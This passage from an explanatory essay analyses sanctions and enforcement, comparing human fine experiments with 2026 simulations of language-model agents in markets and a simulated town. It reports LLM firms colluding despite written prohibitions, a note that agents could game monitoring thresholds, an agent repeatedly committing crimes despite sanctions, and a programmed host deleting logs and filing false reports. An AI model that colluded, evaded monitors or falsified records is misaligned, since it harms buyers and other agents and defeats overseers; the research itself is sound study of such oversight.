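For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design and the agents voted on the proposals. A winning contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that scored well gradually replaced the others.

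| Mechanism | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Two of them, repetition and reputation, require the agents themselves to treat cooperators well and defectors badly. In the reputation games, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record brought little benefit.

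Under a contract, the agents only have to agree on the terms, which most could do, and a program then makes the payments without fail. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agents did. The high scores for contracts are therefore evidence that current models can design suitable sanctions and rewards for themselves when enforcement is perfect and free, but not that they could solve the second-order problem.

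The selection results are encouraging for repetition, which needs no outside enforcer. Repetition scored lower in the mixed population partly because weaker models played badly. Once selection had reduced their share of the population, nearly all agents cooperated.

### Eighteen traders and eight sets of rules

Contracts worked much less well in a more complicated setting. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market with 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. Each agent could produce one of three goods. Producing a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. The agents had to barter, and an agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

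The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules. Agents could always talk to one another. After round 50, Ng and Shen added traders programmed to cheat every time, starting with 4 and reaching 16 by round 151. The table gives the average total payoff of the original 18 agents, whom Ng and Shen call honest.

| Rules | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator carries out trades for agents that both ask it to | 359 | 1,556 |
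| Agents can cut ties with some partners and seek others | 339 | 1,352 |
| Program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Pairs can sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Agents can pay to file complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Agents can spend 1 to remove 3 from another agent | 189 | 685 |

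Mediation did best. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, which makes mediation a form of regimentation that agents can opt into. Agents used it for 58% of trades. Ng and Shen then replaced the programmed cheats with language models and repeatedly rewrote their instructions to find the most damaging attack. The most effective version sent traders messages that combined details of real trades with accusations nobody could check, and flooded them with bad offers. It reduced the honest agents' payoff by 13%, but the market kept working.

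Contracts did slightly worse than communication alone, although they had come first in *CoopEval*, where the agents voted once on a contract for a simple game. In the market, every pair had to negotiate its own contract for each trade, and many did not. The number of trades fell from 12,563 with communication alone to 2,717 with contracts. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The penalty was twice the value of one unit regardless of the size of the trade, so it may have been too small for larger trades.

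Costly sanctions came last, 43% below communication alone. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If every agent had left punishment to others, nobody would have paid for or suffered any sanctions, and the market should have done about as well as it did with communication alone. The gap was also nearly as large in the first 50 rounds, before the programmed cheats arrived. Agents may have wasted resources punishing one another, or the threat of anonymous punishment may have discouraged trade. Because Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, some of the difference could also be chance.

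## Do imposed sanctions change behaviour in experiments?

When an outsider imposes a flat fine on a group, the basic theory predicts that violations will fall if the fine is large enough and otherwise stay the same. In some experiments with people, however, a small fine has made violations more common. Experiments with AI agents are more recent, and their results so far conflict.

### A fine that made more parents late

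Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 pm, and a teacher had to wait with any children whose parents were late. The contract did not mention any consequences for late parents. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came ten or more minutes late owed 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child, added to their monthly bill. The fine ended after twelve weeks.

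| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals fell to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine. They rose to about 20 by the fifth week and stayed high after the fine ended.

Teachers recorded every late parent, so imperfect detection cannot explain the increase in late arrivals. The size of the fine explains part of the result. The fine was 10 shekels, at a time when illegal parking carried a fine of 75 and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 an hour. Parents who valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels therefore had no financial reason to be punctual. But in the basic model, a fine that is too small has no effect on behaviour, so its size does not explain why the number of late arrivals doubled.

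Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, parents did not know how an owner would respond to repeated lateness, and some may have feared she would expel their child. They could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This fits the gradual rise, since parents would have tested the limits over several weeks, and it explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

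The second explanation is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, but now they saw it as a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine was removed, when parents could have gone back to treating the waiting as a favour. To explain that, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They accept that they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

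### What subtraction leaves out

The modified payoff used so far subtracts a sanction and leaves everything else as it was. On either explanation, the day-care fine also weakened the reasons that parents already had for being punctual. Let v be what lateness is worth to a parent, and let m be the combined weight of guilt, embarrassment and fear of unknown consequences, both in shekels. The parent comes late if v is greater than m. After the designer adds a fine of S, these other reasons may have a different weight, m′, and the parent comes late if

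v > S + m′.

The fine therefore makes lateness less attractive only if S is greater than m − m′. A parent with v = 12 and m = 15 is punctual when there is no fine. If a fine of 10 reduces the other reasons to nothing, the parent gains 2 by being late and paying. If the fine then ends and the other reasons don't return, the parent gains 12 by being late. A fine of 20 would have kept this parent punctual whatever happened to m.

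So the result is compatible with the Nash condition, provided the designer calculates the gain from deviating without counting on guilt or fear as part of the sanction. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The result does give designers reason not to assume that a token fine is harmless.

### Later tests of the effect

Fines often deter the behaviour they punish, despite the famous day-care result. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine or the chance of being caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property crimes ran more red lights than others, but a higher fine reduced their violations by the same proportion. Running a red light was already illegal and carried a fine, so raising the fine could not make drivers see a favour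 as something they could buy. The risk that a fine encourages a behaviour may therefore be greatest when it is first imposed on something people had avoided for other reasons.

Survey evidence also conflicts with how the parents in Haifa behaved. People asked about an imaginary day-care centre tend to say that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. But their answers are weaker evidence than the Haifa parents' behaviour, because they do not have to pay the fine or face the teacher.

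Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) looked for the effect under controlled conditions in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. Participants accepted a contract to do a tedious task and received their pay in advance. If they didn't do the task, they kept the money but left their partner with extra work. One group faced no penalty for this, another had to pay the partner a small fine, and the third had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups.

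The average combined two opposite effects. Participants classed as "pro-social" on a separate measure did less of the work when there was a fine, while more selfish participants did more. In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and pro-social participants then complied more. A payment to the person harmed can look like compensation that settles the matter, whereas a payment to a third party is more clearly a penalty.

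Fines do not always work better than compensation. In accident-prevention experiments, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020), in *Fines versus Damages*, kept the payment after an accident the same and varied who received it. Standard theory predicts no difference, but people took less care when they faced a fine that would go to a good cause than when they faced damages. Perhaps paying the fine felt a little like making a donation. A designer may therefore need to consider where people think the money is going as well as the size of the sanction.

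### Weak sanctions that people vote for

A sanction too small to deter anyone can also work better than theory predicts. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, Tyran and Feld (2006) had groups play a public goods game with no law, a law with a severe sanction, or a "mild law" whose sanction was smaller than the gain from breaking it.

According to an earlier version of the paper by Tyran and Feld, severe sanctions stopped free riding almost completely. A law with mild sanctions failed when the experimenters imposed it, but players complied much more when they had chosen it in a vote. Voting for the law made players expect others to cooperate, and those who expected this tended to comply.

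If players cared only about their own money, the vote would make no difference. In the example of the four crews and the restocking fund, a crew gains 12 by withholding its money, whatever the others do. A fine of 4 would reduce the gain to 8, so every crew would still withhold, whoever introduced the fine.

But suppose a crew would feel guilty about withholding when the others pay, as if it had lost 10, but not when the others withhold too. Without a fine, the crew still gains a net 2 by withholding when the others pay. With a fine of 4, it loses a net 2 by withholding when the others pay and gains 8 when they don't. The fine creates a second equilibrium, in which everyone pays, but the crews will reach it only if they expect one another to pay. A successful vote gives them a reason to expect that, but an announcement from outside may not.

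This is one possible explanation. Another is that groups that vote for a law have more cooperative members to begin with, in which case the vote reveals a difference instead of causing it. Not every later experiment has found an advantage from voting, either.

### Two firms run by language models

AI agents may have no guilt for a fine to weaken, but they also may not respond to the fine. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested whether they do by applying the governance graph, with its public ladder of sanctions, to a simulated market.

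Two firms sell two products, A and B. In each round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls by 1 for every two units of it that the firms sell. Economists call this Cournot competition. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns 1,444 per round. If they divide the market, each making 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, each earns 1,800 and buyers pay 70 per unit instead of 63.

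Unlike in the running example, the outcome the regulator wants, competition, is already the Nash equilibrium of a single round, since a firm could gain 200 by breaking the division and selling some of the other's product. The firms can sustain the division only because they meet repeatedly and can respond to what the other did. The regulator is therefore trying to stop the firms from leaving a stable outcome together, rather than to make an unstable outcome stable.

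The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. Agents could see recent prices and quantities and keep notes, but could not talk to each other. There were 90 runs under each of three conditions:

- **No rules:** the agents received only the basic instructions.
- **Written prohibition:** each agent's instructions also banned collusion, market division and the restriction of output, and warned that someone might monitor its decisions.
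- **Ladder of sanctions:** a program searched the market data for signs of collusion. It first gave a firm a warning, which cost nothing. It then imposed fines that rose from 35% to 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds. Firms could regain good standing through rounds without signs of collusion.

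The researchers scored each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). They based the score on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Ladder of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
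| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit of both firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ladder lowered the average score for all six pairs of models. If it had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be about 3%. The prohibition reduced the average score for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

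This is good evidence that the ladder changed the agents' behaviour. It is less clear why it did, or whether the agents colluded less.

### Fines or notices?

Under the ladder, each firm received a notice every round. The notice listed what the regulator was monitoring, both firms' current standing and, for a firm in trouble, how many more clean rounds it needed. It also advised such a firm to "diversify across commodities". The collusion score mostly measures a lack of diversification, so an agent that followed the advice would have lowered the score even if it was indifferent to fines.

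The written prohibition contained no such feedback, and no group of agents received the notices without the fines or the fines without the notices. The experiment therefore tests the whole package against a fixed paragraph of text. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried out several versions of the ladder in pilot runs and chose the settings that worked best, which gave it a further advantage over the prohibition. (The results in the table come from new runs after they had fixed the settings.)

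The number of sanctions suggests that the threat alone was not enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. In the basic model nobody has to pay a fine, but here the firms paid an average of nearly five per run. The firms may have learned from these losses or from the notices that came with them, or the program may have fined some firms that were competing normally.

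There is some evidence that AI agents respond to an authority that cannot fine them. Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, simulated pedestrians escaping a fire in a small town where officers at some junctions told people to hold back. Agents running on GPT-4o chose to break traffic rules 5% of the time when they were within three tiles of an officer and 65% of the time when more than twelve tiles away. Much of this difference was built in, because the agents' software had them judge the risk of breaking a rule partly by how close an officer was. Simpler agents running on the same model obeyed the officers only 16% of the time.

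Even the simpler agents may have responded a little to an officer's presence. In another scenario, 58% of them copied pedestrians who crossed against the lights, compared with 42% the next day, when an officer stood silently nearby. Notices could plausibly have had a similar effect on the firms. Running the market again with the same notices but no deductions from profit, and then with deductions but no notices, would test this.

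### Was there much profit to deter?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't estimate the expected sanction or the extra profit from colluding, so they don't show that the ladder met their condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ.

The payoffs allow a rough estimate of how often firms would have to be fined to deter collusion. Full division of the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round (1,800 − 1,444). The lowest fine is 630 (35% of 1,800), so a firm would have to be fined in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colluded. If the fine were the whole 1,800, 20% would be enough. The paper counts fines, but that count isn't enough to work out what share of colluding rounds led to one.

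The agents may also have gained very little from what the researchers scored as collusion. Two competing firms together earn 2,889 per round, so the 79,829 that the firms earned without rules equals the profit from 27.6 rounds of competition. The paper quotes a notice from round 25, so runs lasted at least that long. If they lasted exactly 25 rounds, the firms earned about 11% more than they would have by competing, compared with 25% more under full division. If they lasted 28 rounds or more, the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

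This is possible because firms can specialise without restricting output. In the experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Those quantities would count as severe collusion under the score, even though firms earn slightly less (1,438 each) and buyers pay less (57.5) than under competition.

The score can also miss real collusion. If each firm made 30 units of each product, both would earn 1,500 and buyers would pay 70, the same as under full division, but the score would be 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates. Another of the program's signals, which flags firms that keep making similar quantities, might still catch them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to game fixed thresholds, and that testing only two firms that cannot communicate is narrow.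 A regulator worried about buyers would do better to measure prices and total output directly.

The experiment shows that escalating sanctions with detailed feedback can push AI agents towards the behaviour that the regulator measures. The temptation the agents faced may have been weak, so the experiment does not show that fines can overcome a strong one.

### A town where the main offender kept offending

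*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, November 2026) reported much less success with sanctions. The researchers built a simulated town where ten AI agents could work, talk, vote, move around and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. The town was a new version of Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which a society of ten agents running on a Grok model turned violent and all ten died within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used only a Grok model, as the hardest case.

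A victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender was sanctioned if the report was proven. Under one set of rules, proof depended on witnesses, and a report's probability of success came from Australian police statistics. Under the other, every action left a signed record, so every accurate report was proven.

The first comparison was a poor test, because agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime and rarely did. Over five runs, there were 191 crimes without any enforcement, 267 with proof by witnesses and 260 with the signed record. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere and ran each system five more times, for two simulated days per run:

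| | Proof by witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
| Reports proven | 21 | 36 |

The signed record made proof much more reliable, and crimes were lower with it in four of the five pairs of runs. But the new runs had no group without enforcement, so the only available comparison is with the earlier runs, which had 12.7 crimes per day without enforcement. The new runs had 15.4 per day with witnesses and 11.8 with the record. The record was therefore at best a small improvement over no enforcement, and the number of crimes varied widely between runs with the same rules.

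Sanctions had little visible effect on the agents that received them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that offenders typically committed another crime about one game hour later. Each agent had one turn per hour, so this was usually its next turn. Of the 57 sanctions, 49 were followed by another crime, and seven of the other eight came just before the run ended.

Almost all of these sanctions fell on one agent, Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, Anchor treated a report in its reasoning as further conflict and not as a drawback.

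The sanction was also too small to deter crime. Intimidation, the most common crime, earned an agent 80 points of Influence, which raised its pay. The agent lost 210 points if a report was proven. But victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimate that the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. An agent that wanted only Influence would have kept offending under either system. Deterring it would have required a sanction of more than about 240 points with the record or 500 with witnesses.

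A larger sanction might not have stopped Anchor. In some of the earlier runs, the researchers removed the benefits of Influence, with no consistent effect on crime, which suggests that the points did not motivate it. The bounded-gain result assumes that agents mind the sanction, and Anchor apparently did not. In the market, by contrast, fines reduced the profit the agents had been told to maximise.

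The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. They committed 28 crimes with witnesses and 11 with the signed record. But here too the announcement changed along with the enforcement. Agents under the signed record read that "a reported crime is always proven", while those under witnesses read only that it might be, so either the proof or the announcement could explain the difference.

Reporting a crime was also risky. In the second set of runs, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, as free riders in some of the human experiments took revenge on the people who punished them. An agent that expects retaliation has less reason to report, which lowers the expected sanction further.

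### Blocking the crimes instead

The researchers also tried regimentation, adding a rule that refused any attempt to use the four crime tools. No crimes occurred in the eight runs with this rule, but agents still made 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. The rule evidently prevented crimes without removing Anchor's tendency to attempt them.

There was no crime because the town's software did not carry out the forbidden commands. A version with an incomplete rule was more informative. It let agents commit each type of crime a limited number of times, and in one run they used up their allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. A designer who blocks one harmful action therefore has to consider what agents will do instead.

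Blocking also works only if a program can recognise the harmful action. Intimidation was a separate command in this town, so the software could refuse it. An agent could still mislead or insult others in ordinary messages. The researchers did not measure whether this happened, or how much a strict rule would interfere with useful work where the same action can be harmful or harmless.

### A host that sanctions the innocent

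Trustworthy software judged the reports in the experiments described so far. In the last of their four studies, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let the one that included Anchor run the town. As host, it decided which actions to block, kept the only log and judged every report.

When the host was honest, there were no crimes. The researchers then programmed it to let its own agents commit crimes, delete those crimes from the log, and regularly file false reports against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes. Agents filed 42 complaints about these crimes, and the host upheld none. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions.

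The alternative was a shared record with no host. Each organisation checked actions for itself, and an action took effect only if every organisation other than the agent's own approved it. A report needed confirmation from every organisation except that of the accused. Under these rules, the same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions.

| Five runs of each | Crimes | False reports upheld |
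|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | none filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, no cheating | 0 | none filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheats | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The researchers wrote the cheats, so the study does not measure how often a real host would cheat. It illustrates Hurwicz's problem of who guards the guardians, and one way to reduce it, which is to stop organisations from judging their own agents. Under the shared record's approval rule, a dishonest organisation could presumably also block the others' legitimate actions, but the researchers did not include this among the cheats. The agents also had no means of attacking the record itself.

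The agents did little to protect themselves. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected those in the honest organisations to stop filing complaints that had no effect, but these agents filed 3 on the first day and 24 on the second. They also didn't retaliate more than they had under an honest host. They could have proposed removing the host's agents from the town, but none did. At least in this simulation, the designer could not rely on the agents to notice that the sanctioner was corrupt and act on it.

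Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it, so they have a stake in its success. They registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published their code and data, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. A bigger problem is that the test was narrow. Each condition had only three to five runs, all runs used the same model, and one agent committed most of the crimes. Other models, or a town where many agents were tempted to offend a little, could respond quite differently to sanctions.

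### What agents need to know about a sanction

The cheating host imposed sanctions of the usual size through the usual procedure, but they had no connection to violations. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues discuss conditions of this kind in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that societies of AI agents need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, not simply more punishment.

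In the market, the notices helped make sanctions interpretable by stating what the regulator was monitoring and how a firm could recover. The fines rose in steps, and clean rounds restored a firm's standing. If these features matter as much as the position paper suggests, some of the ladder's success may be due to them and not just to the size of the fines. In the human experiments, a vote may have made a mild law seem more legitimate, as well as changing what people expected of one another.

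The four conditions also address what an agent expects to happen if it stops the penalised behaviour, which the modified payoff leaves out. If a firm believes it will keep paying fines whatever it does, a heavier fine gives it no reason to change its behaviour.

The position paper proposes studying groups of agents in repeated games while varying the models, the enforcement and how offenders can make amends, but it does not test these ideas itself. In the market, for example, researchers could keep the fines unchanged but remove the route back to good standing. If firms then colluded more after their first fine, that would be evidence that the chance to recover had helped make the sanctions work.
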